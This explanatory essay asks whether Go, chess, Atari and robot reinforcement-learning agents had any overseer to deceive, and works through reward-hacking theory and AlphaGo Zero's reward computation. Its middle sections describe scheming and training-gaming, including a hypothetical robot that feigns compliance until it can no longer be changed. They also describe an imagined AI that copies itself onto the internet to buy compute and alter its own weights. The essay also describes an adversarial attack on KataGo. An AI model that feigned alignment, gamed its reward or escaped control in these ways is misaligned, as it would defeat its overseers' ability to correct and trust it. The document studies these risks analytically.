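# Why Go, chess, Atari and simulated robots gave learning agents no overseer to deceive

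## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In the 2010s researchers used it to build programs that played Go and chess better than any person, learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and made simulated robots walk and run. The claim is that these agents had no one to deceive while they were learning, and nothing to gain from deceiving an evaluator. For example, a chess program is scored on whether it wins, and it cannot change the result of a game by misleading its makers. Winning is also what its makers wanted it to do.

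Silver and Sutton (2025) describe these settings similarly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They call the games and simulators of that period "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", and contrast them with a reality full of open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They are concerned with capability, specifically that agents of this kind never moved from simulation to the real world. But "closed", "singular" and "precisely defined" are different properties, and the claim about deception depends on more than one of them.

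### Learning a game by trial and error

In Pong, an Atari game with two paddles and a ball, the program receives the screen as a grid of numbers at every moment and has to move its paddle up or down. Each move is called an action, and the policy is the rule that turns a screen into a move. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The network typically outputs a probability, say 0.6 for "up", and the program draws at random, so it sometimes makes the less likely move and observes the result.

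An episode is one complete attempt, which here is a single rally from serve to point. When the rally ends, the game's own code produces a number called the reward, which is +1 if the ball got past the opponent and −1 if the program missed it.

Learning happens in the update. Suppose the program plays 50 rallies of about 150 moves each and wins 10 of them. The training algorithm makes each of the 1,500 moves in the won rallies slightly more probable in similar situations, and each of the 6,000 moves in the lost rallies slightly less probable. In symbols, write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a on seeing screen s, θ for the weights, and R for the reward of the episode. Each move then changes the weights by the rule

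θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is a small step size and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to nudge the weights so that action a becomes more likely. This is crude. A fine return early in a rally counts against the policy if it misses the ball ten seconds later. Over many thousands of rallies, though, good returns turn up more often in rallies that end well, and the errors wash out.

In this rule, R only multiplies the change to the weights. The network does not receive R as an input, and the procedure does not require the policy to represent reward, training, or the people who set the training up.

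Other algorithms use different arithmetic. Some estimate how much reward each action will bring and then choose the action with the highest estimate. The loop of action, reward and update is the same, and it also applies to board games. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) treats a board position as a state, a move as an action, a strategy as a policy, and the score of the final position as the reward. The reward is commonly +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with 0 for every position before the end. For a simulated robot, the actions are forces at the joints, and the reward might be the distance the body has travelled.

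### Evaluators and overseers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, divides producing and using the reward R into stages. A system collects information about the agent's behaviour, assesses it, assigns a number, stores the number and uses it to change the agent's weights. A person, a model trained on people's judgements or some other automatic process may make the assessment. The evaluator is whatever turns behaviour into reward. In Pong, it is a few lines of code that check whether the ball has passed a paddle.

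An overseer is a person or model that judges what the policy does and whose judgement affects the reward or the training. Pong's scoring code is an evaluator but not an overseer, because it makes no judgement of the policy that could be mistaken. An expert who reads a chatbot's answers and marks them from one to ten is both an evaluator and an overseer.

Silver and Sutton make a related but different distinction. They separate rewards based on human prejudgement, as when an expert approves a cake recipe after reading it, from rewards that measure consequences, as when someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. They count the second kind as grounded in the environment even when a person supplies the reward. But that person is still an overseer who can be deceived. Diners can be wrong about what they ate, and a system that learned to influence their reports could get more reward than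 the cake's taste justified.

*Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two traditions of writing reward functions. In the Atari and Go tradition, the reward encodes an outcome the designer hopes for, such as a high score or a won race. In the chatbot tradition, the reward comes from a model trained on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes worries that when behaviour is judged, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Such training consistently discourages detected lies but only patchily discourages lying itself. It is hard to construct an equivalent for Pong, where a player loses a point when the ball passes the paddle, whether or not anybody notices.

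### Three properties in one claim

"No evaluator worth deceiving" combines an exact evaluator, a closed environment and the absence of an overseer. An evaluator is exact when its score is the intended success itself, not a stand-in for it. An environment is closed when the agent's actions can change the state of the game but not the scorer, the training process or anything outside the game. In some everyday cases, only one of these conditions is missing.

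A typing course might score its pupils by keystrokes per minute and ignore errors. Pupils cannot tamper with the scoring program, and no teacher looks at the page, but a pupil who types nonsense very fast still gets top marks. The evaluator is inexact because it uses keystrokes as a proxy for typing well, and the gap between the two lets a pupil score higher while typing worse.

At a bowling alley, a machine counts fallen pins. Knocking down pins is the point of the game, and no person judges the play. But suppose the console for correcting the score stands beside the lane, where any player can type in a strike. The counting rule is still good, but the environment is open because players can change the score without knocking down pins.

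A football referee applies a rule that defines a foul, and no player can write in the referee's notebook. But the referee has to go by what he saw, so a forward who falls over convincingly may win a penalty for a foul that never happened. Football therefore doesn't meet the condition that there be no overseer to mislead.

The cases are not perfectly separate. Once the bowler has typed in a false strike, or the referee has awarded the penalty, the recorded score no longer matches real success, just as in the typing course. But the mismatch arises differently in each case, which affects how much the cheat has to understand. The typist can stumble on the trick with no idea who wrote the program. The bowler needs the right keys, which he might also find by accident. The forward benefits from some picture of what the referee can see and will believe, although a player could also pick up the habit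 of falling over simply because it has worked. A model of another mind gives a direct advantage only in the referee's case, and the claim about game-playing agents is essentially about that advantage.

### Training-gaming and scheming

Deceiving an evaluator is only one kind of deception. Carlsmith writes about systems that misrepresent their own motives, particularly to the people who train them. He sets aside the case of Meta's CICERO, a system trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. CICERO promised England support in the North Sea, then told Germany to move there because England believed the promise. This was a lie to another player inside the game, like a poker program's bluff.

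He adapts the term training-gaming from earlier work by Ajeya Cotra. A system is training-gaming when it understands the process that is training it and deliberately aims at some part of the process that assigns reward for the episode. He compares this to engineers at a widget factory. Some try to make good widgets and get good performance reviews as a result, while others aim at the reviews. The two kinds may behave identically for years, so one cannot tell from high reward alone which kind of engineer, or policy, one has.

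Carlsmith then divides training-gaming by motive. In terminal training-gaming, a system wants reward for its own sake, like an employee who loves a good review. In instrumental training-gaming, it wants reward as a means to something else, like an employee who wants a good review to get a raise. The further aim need not be sinister, as in his example of a system that wants its designers to get raises and knows that its own high reward will bring them about.

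A system is scheming when it seeks reward now so that it, or other AI systems, will have more power later. The most common account of why this might work is that training alters a system that gets low reward, perhaps including its goals, but leaves the goals in place if reward is high. A system with a goal of its own would then have reason to score well until it was no longer at risk of being altered. Carlsmith illustrates this with a hypothetical robot from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Its trainers want it to go to point A, but it wants to go to point B. It goes to A throughout training, then to B once nobody can change it any more. Carlsmith treats it as unproven that high reward would protect a goal in this way.

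Carlsmith's summary, *New report*, lists three prerequisites for scheming: situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the episode, and the belief that getting reward on the episode is a way to gain power. A system has situational awareness if it understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly what the world around it is like. Some forms of training-gaming require more of this awareness than others.

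| Behaviour | What the policy must know | What the policy must want |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal training-gaming | That it is in training, and what the training rewards | Reward on the episode |
| Instrumental training-gaming | The same, and how reward leads to its further aim | Something else that reward would bring about |
| Scheming | The same, and that reward now leads to power later | Something beyond the end of the episode that power would serve |

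A game of chess is a natural episode, but Carlsmith points out that calling something an episode does not settle how far ahead training pushes a policy to look. He defines an episode as the span over which training actively penalises a policy for ignoring the consequences of its actions. He cites an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which each day's agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. With each day treated as a separate episode, one would expect training to teach the agent to take the point. Simple policy-gradient methods, the family to which the Pong rule belongs, did so. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought, sometimes produced an agent that gave almost nine times in ten, because the good days that followed earlier gifts had raised its estimate for giving.

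Selection between agents can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and trainers who keep whichever agent did best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the final one would have an edge. He calls the set-up unrealistic, and neither example comes close to scheming. But they show that a game's ending does not by itself prevent training from favouring behaviour that reaches past the end.

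### Designers and judges

People had a part in all of these projects. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (2022) notes that in ordinary reinforcement learning a user or designer chooses the reward and how the state is presented to the program. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) observes that users of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, must decide how to weigh winning against the margin of victory if they want both to count. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed DeepMind's claim that an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, had mastered Go without human knowledge. Its engineers had built in the procedure for searching through possible moves and given the network a structure that suited the game.

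Designers also watched win rates, abandoned stalled runs, changed the settings and started again. Their judgement affected which policies survived, so on a loose reading of the definition they were overseers. But their opinion of a move never became part of the reward R. A policy that lost a game received the same −1 whether or not the engineers had admired its play.

The engineers' influence came mostly between runs, and Carlsmith counts it as a form of selection. He mentions "grad student descent", the habit of trying many learning algorithms and keeping the ones that work, but thinks it is generally too weak compared with the training updates to matter much for the chances of getting a schemer. Even so, a policy that somehow knew about the engineers would have had someone to impress, so "no overseer" is defensible only in the narrow sense that no one's judgment served as the reward.

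### The question

As of 2023, Carlsmith knew of no AI system, in games or elsewhere, in which scheming had arisen naturally. Byrnes argues that both of his reward traditions would eventually produce schemers, so even a well-chosen outcome would not keep a more capable agent honest. He suggests that a future system that wanted only to win video games could still gain from getting a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy might buy computing power or break back into the laboratory to change the weights. This plan requires a way out, but it doesn't depend on a flaw in the game's score or a judge who can be fooled.

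There are two possible explanations for why the game-playing agents of the 2010s did not scheme. An exact score, a sealed environment and the lack of a judge may have left them nothing to gain by it. Or they may have been the wrong kind of agent, with no knowledge that they were in training and no goals that outlasted a game, in which case they would not have schemed even in front of a judge who was easy to fool. How much of the absence does each explanation account for, and did the three properties hold in all the settings that the claim covers?

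## When measured success and intended success come apart

The typing course can give a pupil a better mark for typing worse. AI researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of it. The definition provides a strict test of whether an evaluator is exact, and very few evaluators pass it.

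### The definition

The definition compares two reward functions, which are rules that assign a number to each action in each state. R₁ is the proxy, which training uses, and R₂ is the true reward, which expresses what the designers want even if nobody has written it down.

For a policy π, J₁(π) is the expected return under R₁, meaning the total reward that π collects on average over many attempts. (Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.) J₂(π) is the same average under R₂. Π is the set of policies under consideration. In a given environment, R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

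J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If Π contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable. A switch that raises the proxy return but leaves the true return unchanged does not count as a failure.

This is a cautious definition of what could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about which policies training will pass through, because learning algorithms are erratic and often settle on policies well short of the best. They count tampering with the reward signal as a special case, so the definition covers the bowler at the scoring console as well as the typist. The inequalities in the definition do not depend on what the policy knows.

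### An example with three policies

Suppose a program learning to take dictation has three possible policies. It can type carefully, type hurriedly with many mistakes, or type nonsense very fast. Its designers want correct words. The figures below are invented averages for one test, with two scores the designers might use as the reward.

| Policy | Correct words (true reward) | Error-free sentences (first proxy) | Keystrokes (second proxy) |
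|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 5 | 300 |
| Hurried | 30 | 1 | 400 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Scoring by error-free sentences ranks the three policies in the same order as the designers would. No switch among the three raises that score while lowering the number of correct words, so the two measures form an unhackable pair on this set of policies. Scoring by keystrokes reverses the order. Switching from careful to hurried typing raises the keystroke score from 300 to 400 but loses 20 correct words, and switching from hurried typing to nonsense raises it further but loses the remaining 30.

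Under a fourth policy, the program tosses a fair coin before each test, then types carefully if it lands heads and types nonsense if it lands tails. On average, this produces 25 correct words and 2.5 error-free sentences, compared with 30 and 1 for hurried typing. Switching from hurried typing to the coin toss raises the sentence score but loses five correct words. The sentence score was not hackable with the first three policies, but adding this mixture of two of them makes it hackable.

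The two measures can disagree because hurried typing falls at a different point between nonsense and careful typing on each. It is 60 per cent of the way in correct words but only 20 per cent in error-free sentences. If hurried typing had averaged 3 error-free sentences, it would have been 60 per cent of the way on both measures, and no mixture could have made them disagree.

### The theorem for random policies

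Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. They consider environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable and the policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. The theorem needs three more terms:

- A reward function is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same expected return.
- Two reward functions are equivalent on Π if they put its policies in the same order, ties included.
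- Π contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities.

If a set of policies Π contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. This result applies to the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, because that set contains an open set.

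The paper's abstract mentions only one way for a pair of reward functions to be unhackable over all stochastic policies, which is for one of them to be constant. The theorem also allows pairs that rank the policies identically, and Skalse's summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives both conditions. Only the second matters for game-playing agents, because an agent could not learn anything from a reward that is the same for every policy.

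The reason for the theorem is that expected return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s,a) is the number of times that a policy can expect to take action a in state s, again with later visits possibly counting for less. Expected return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, added up:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

A policy that expects to collect a reward of 2 three times and a reward of −1 once has an expected return of 5.

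Each policy can be treated as a point in space, with its visit counts as coordinates, and each reward function as a steady slope across that space. Suppose there are only two coordinates, so the policies lie on a map, with x measuring distance east and y distance north. Let the proxy return be y and the true return y + 0.1x. The two slopes point in almost the same direction, but a move of 20 units west and 1 unit north raises the proxy return by 1 and changes the true return by 1 − 2 = −1. A smaller move in the same direction also raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, so the move can be shrunk to fit inside any open set of policies. Such a move exists unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction. Because each slope is the same everywhere on the map, reward functions that rank policies the same way throughout one small open region rank all policies the same way.

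In the dictation example, the program has to remember the result of one coin toss for the whole test. A policy whose probabilities depend only on the current state must instead randomise again at each step, like someone in a hallway who chooses left or right at every step rather than once at the start. The theorem also covers policies of this kind, but the proof takes longer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result differently, by comparing how the two returns change as the action probabilities change.

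The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a competent learning algorithm would never settle on the others. The policies within any fixed margin of the best return still contain an open set. So do the nearly deterministic policies and, according to Skalse's summary, the policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy.

### Finite sets of policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. With two actions and ten states there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies, and a finite set contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues prove a more favorable result for finite sets. For any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is another reward function that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to the first, and not equivalent to it.

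The proof starts with R₁ and gradually changes it into −R₁, which reverses every ranking. At some point, two policies that R₁ ranked differently must tie for the first time. The reward function at that point ties some policies that R₁ ranked differently but reverses no rankings.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, they always do. A second reward function can then only keep the policies' order, reverse it or tie them, which makes the two reward functions equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The correction is minor, since most sets of policies meet the condition.

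A simplified reward is easy to get wrong, even on finite sets. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that assigns value only to the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. A proxy that ignores differences in value is just as easy to get wrong. Assigning 1 to every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

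The safe cases also stop being safe when policies can be random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, every other day on average, scores 0.5 a day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 but does twice as much good.

In a summary, Skalse doubts that the finite case helps much in practice, because the proof alters a reward function so slightly that it stays almost the same on the chosen policies. Training also adjusts a policy like the one for Pong through small changes in its probabilities, so the theorem about open sets fits better than the one about finite sets.

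### What a nearly right score can cost

When all possible policies are considered, then, a nearly right score does not guarantee safety from exploitation. An evaluator that gives an agent anything to learn is safe only if it ranks policies in the same order as the designers would. Its numbers can differ from theirs. For example, designers can add bonuses for promising positions without changing any policy's expected return, as long as later rewards cancel the bonuses out. Go can meet this standard because a reward for winning ranks policies by how often they win, but many Atari scores cannot.

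Hackability is a yes-or-no property, however, so it doesn't distinguish slight losses from ruinous ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that we can know a pair of reward functions is hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study the worst case. They give each state of a finite world a true value between 0 and 1, let a proxy disagree about some fraction of the states, and ask where an agent ends up as it gets better at reaching the states the proxy values most. If the true values are not all equal and no state has a true value of 1, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be enough to produce the worst possible outcome.

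In one example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, turning one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both causes a crash, worth 0. If a proxy gets the first three values right but gives the crash a value of 1, a strong optimiser will crash the trains. Twenty switches would have over a million settings, so a proxy could be right about more than 99.9999 per cent of them and still lead the optimiser to choose a disaster. If some settings are perfect, the proxy must also undervalue all of them for this to happen, which takes more errors.

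This shows what a bad proxy could do, but most single errors would be harmless. For example, valuing one turn at 0.6 instead of 0.7 would not change where the trains end up.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a behaviour with a low score and great true value as evidence of a gap, even when the agent is very unlikely to learn that behaviour, as with an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting a reversal only if the true loss exceeds some threshold, and weighting reversals by how likely they are to arise in training.

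### Measuring from a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the standard too strict to describe realistic proxies. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track success in the kind of behaviour they have in mind. So they pick a base policy π₀, such as ordinary human driving, and require the two rewards to correlate over the states and actions that π₀ visits:

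E[ (R₁(s,a) − J₁(π₀))/σ₁ × (R₂(s,a) − J₂(π₀))/σ₂ ] = r, with r > 0

E is the average over states and actions, weighted by how often the base policy visits them. J₁(π₀) and J₂(π₀) are here average rewards per step, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The result, r, is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, J₂(π) < J₂(π₀).

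The correlation condition excludes reward functions that nobody would have considered a proxy. For example, if R₁ were −R₂, optimising it would be disastrous, but nobody would call it reward hacking.

In one test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The designers want short journeys and use average speed as a proxy, which is reasonable because the two go together in normal traffic. When trained on average speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while vehicles on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell to about −57,000, compared with −2,300 for the base policy. The researchers found the same pattern in all five of their settings: the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy made the true reward worse.

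Their definition also supports a guarantee for imperfect proxies. Measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, and let χ² stand for how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

With invented values of r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6, so any proxy improvement above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. But this holds only for policies that keep to states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the two rewards can differ without limit everywhere else, and hard optimisation may lead there.

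The two definitions give different results in the dictation example. By the first definition, error-free sentences are a hackable proxy over all mixtures of the three policies. But careful typing has the best sentence score and is also truly the best policy, so a fully optimised program could not do worse than any base policy. Optimising the keystroke score leads to nonsense. This is reward hacking by the second definition if the base policy is hurried typing and keystrokes correlate with correct words within it. If the base policy is already nonsense, it is not reward hacking, because the program has not got worse.

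The verdict therefore depends on the base policy, which we are free to choose. Marklund and colleagues add that a policy can fall below a very good base policy without doing any harm, and that a single reference point can't show whether a shortfall is small or large. For an agent that learns a game from scratch, random play would be an obvious base policy, but it is a very low standard.

The two definitions are nearly the same when Π has only two members. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the first definition to a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the proxy. A reversal between those two is essentially what Laidlaw and colleagues call hacking, without the correlation condition. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is better for judging whether an exploit did damage. The claim that game-playing agents had nothing to exploit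 requires the first, stricter definition, because it has to hold for any policy training might find.

### Whose success, and how narrowly stated

Both definitions take the true reward as given, but somebody has to supply it. Marklund and colleagues use it to represent the designer's preferences, which they assume the designer could write out with enough time but may not have. But one person may want a Go program to win, another may want it to win by as many points as possible, and a third may want games that human players can learn from. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss matches the first person's preference exactly but not the second's, because a policy could earn more reward by winning slightly more often, even if its margins were much smaller.

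Measured and intended success will always match if the intention is defined narrowly enough. If the researchers behind an Atari agent wanted only a high score, no high-scoring behaviour could disappoint them, and calling the match "exact" would mean very little. The word is useful only if one can state the intended success without mentioning the score, preferably before training starts. Go passes this test easily, because people wanted to win at it long before anyone wrote a reward function for it.

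Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when used as a proxy for people's broad values. But hackability is relative to an environment and a set of policies, so this need not rule out an exact score for Go, even though the people who built Go programs surely cared about more than Go. If a policy can only place stones on a simulated board, its choices barely affect anything else that its designers value, and even their broad values would rank policies mainly by how well they play. If the designers also preferred, say, elegant games, the score would not match their values exactly, though the mismatch would not be dangerous. If the same program could also act outside the game, ranking policies by wins alone could leave out a great deal that its designers cared about. The exactness of a Go score therefore depends partly on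 the environment being closed.

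## How Go and chess programs computed their reward

The rules of Go determine who has won, so programmers who want a winning program do not have to invent a proxy for success. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero turned those rules into a reward. But the rules alone did not decide every training game, because the program could also resign.

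In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in the full game. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores points for the area of the board they control, White gets some extra points for moving second, and the higher score wins.

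### One game of self-play

AlphaGo Zero played both sides. Before each move, its neural network received 17 grids of zeros and ones. Eight showed the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight showed the opponent's, and the last showed which colour was to move. The network received no score and no information about the training run. It produced 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a number between −1 and 1 that estimated who would win.

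The program then searched ahead from the current position by running 1,600 simulations. Each simulation followed a line of play, and at every step it took the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the positions that the search has so far reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

U = k · P · √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

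Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. The bonus is large for a move with a high P that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reached a new position, the network estimated its value, and the search included that estimate in the average Q of every move that led there. If a simulation reached the end of a game, the rules determined the value instead.

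The program favoured the moves its search had tried most often. If the search had tried three moves 800, 600 and 200 times, the program would choose among them at random with probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 during the first 30 moves of a game. After that, it would always play the one tried 800 times. To keep the games varied, the programmers also added random noise to P at the start of each search, so that even an unpromising move might be tried.

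A game ended when both sides passed, when one side resigned, or after 722 moves, which is twice the number of points on the board. The code then determined the winner and stored each position from the game with its search probabilities π and a result z, which was +1 if the player to move in that position won the game and −1 if that player lost.

### From the result to the weights

Training drew batches of 2,048 positions from the most recent 500,000 games. For each batch, it adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

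l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one. If the network estimated v = 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so training changes the weights more.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's probabilities π. If the network gave the three moves above probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, this term would be about 1.22. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.97 if p matched π. The network therefore learns to propose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find.

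The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The reward z appears only in the first term. Under the rule for Pong, the result of a rally multiplied the change to each move's probability. In AlphaGo Zero, the result of a game corrects the estimate v instead of directly making the winner's moves more likely. Better estimates lead later searches to better moves, and the second term trains the network to propose those moves.

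AlphaGo Zero's network therefore learned to predict its own reward, which the Pong rule never required. But predicting the reward was the same task as predicting the winner. A network with a good enough model of Go could do this perfectly, and including the fact that training used the result would not have improved its predictions.

In its first full run, the program started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

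### Draws and zero-sum scoring

Chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, can end in a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to both games in AlphaZero, which scored a draw as 0. AlphaZero estimated the average result, whereas AlphaGo Zero had estimated its probability of winning.

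A program's designers choose the value of a draw. At 0, a certain draw is worth as much as an even gamble between winning and losing. This matches the usual tournament practice of awarding half a point for a draw. But a player who must win the last round to take the title should prefer the gamble, a preference AlphaZero's reward would not reflect.

Both programs' rewards were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gained, the other lost. In self-play the same network plays both sides, so its average reward is zero whether it plays brilliantly or at random. The network cannot raise this total by any means, good or bad. (For the same reason, the total says nothing about progress, and the researchers had to measure strength by playing different versions against each other.)

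If the programmers had instead awarded one point for every captured stone, two copies of a program could have learned to let each other capture stones. If each captured 100, both would score 100 without needing to play well. Subtracting the opponent's captures would remove this incentive, because each side would score 100 − 100 = 0.

A score can be zero-sum without being exact. A reward of +1 for whoever captures more stones would be zero-sum, but it would teach a program to chase captures even when doing so lost the game. AlphaGo Zero played somewhat like this after three hours of training, capturing stones greedily as human beginners do. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. Its reward depended on winning, so a version that gave up a few stones to win could replace a greedy one.

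### Scoring a finished board

AlphaGo Zero's training games used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that a computer can apply without judging the position. A player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that connects, directly or through other empty intersections, only to their own stones. Empty intersections connected to both colours count for neither player.

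On a 5 by 5 board, Black fills column 3, White fills column 4, and White gets 2.5 extra points. The board on the right has one more white stone, at the top of column 1.

```
. . B W .        W . B W .
. . B W .        . . B W .
. . B W .        . . B W .
. . B W .        . . B W .
. . B W .        . . B W .
```

| | Left board | Right board |
|---|---|---|
| Black's stones | 5 | 5 |
| Empty points that lead only to Black | 10 | 0 |
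| **Black's score** | **15** | **5** |
| White's stones | 5 | 6 |
| Empty points that lead only to White | 5 | 5 |
| White's extra points | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **White's score** | **12.5** | **13.5** |
| Empty points that lead to both | 0 | 9 |

On the left, Black wins by 15 to 12.5. If both players pass in the position on the right, White wins by 13.5 to 5. The single white stone adds one point to White's score and removes ten from Black's, because it occupies one of Black's points and the other nine now connect to stones of both colours, so they count for neither player.

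People would score the right-hand board differently. After a game, players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. The white stone in the corner is dead, so Black would win by 15 to 12.5.

Black loses on the right-hand board only by passing before capturing the stone. Capturing it first lets Black get the same result under Tromp-Taylor scoring. This takes two moves, one on each empty point beside the stone. If White passes in the meantime, Black ends up with all 15 points again, because a stone in a player's own territory scores the same as the empty point it covers.

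The researchers chose this method because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. A network that starts with random moves will presumably stop many games in that state. They scored the program's matches under Chinese rules, so it was tested on a slightly different game from the one it trained on. The difference matters only when dead stones remain on the board, so a program that captures them all before passing wins under both sets of rules.

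### Where something other than the rules decided

To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its value estimates for the current position and for the best next position both fell below a threshold that marked the game as clearly lost. The other side then received +1, although nobody had scored the board.

In these games the reward depended on a learned model's value estimate, so the estimate was a kind of overseer. If the network wrongly rated a winning position as lost, the program would resign, and the game would be stored as a loss, which would confirm the mistake.

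The researchers limited this problem by switching off resignation in 10 per cent of the games and counting how often the side that would have resigned went on to win. The program automatically set the resignation threshold to keep these false positives below 5 per cent. The check is good but imperfect because the same network played both sides of the test games. If neither side could find the winning line, resigning would seem to have been right.

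One side could profit by misleading the other into resigning a won game. But both sides used the same network and saw the same board, so misleading play would have had to cause an error in the network that produced it. Any gain for one side was also a loss for the other. This left much less room for manipulation than a separate judge with its own weaknesses would have.

The limit on game length created a different problem. In Go, the code scored the board after 722 moves. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's programmers set a limit based on the typical length of a game and scored anything longer as a draw. Chess has no such rule, so a losing player could get a 0 instead of a −1 by prolonging the game. A policy could have learned this without knowing anything about its trainers, since AlphaZero's network received the number of moves played as an input. This gap between the reward and chess as people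 play it is real but narrow, because it helps only a player who can survive until the limit.

AlphaGo Zero also used match results to decide which network would generate the training games. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. This threshold limited the role of luck, since a network that was only equally strong would pass about one time in fifty. No person judged the matches, but a network could pass by beating that one opponent without being stronger in general, just as paper beats rock but loses to scissors.

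AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest network. It still won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so the test was evidently not essential.

### The passing attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

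The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. Even without search, KataGo was about as strong as one of the hundred best players in Europe. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

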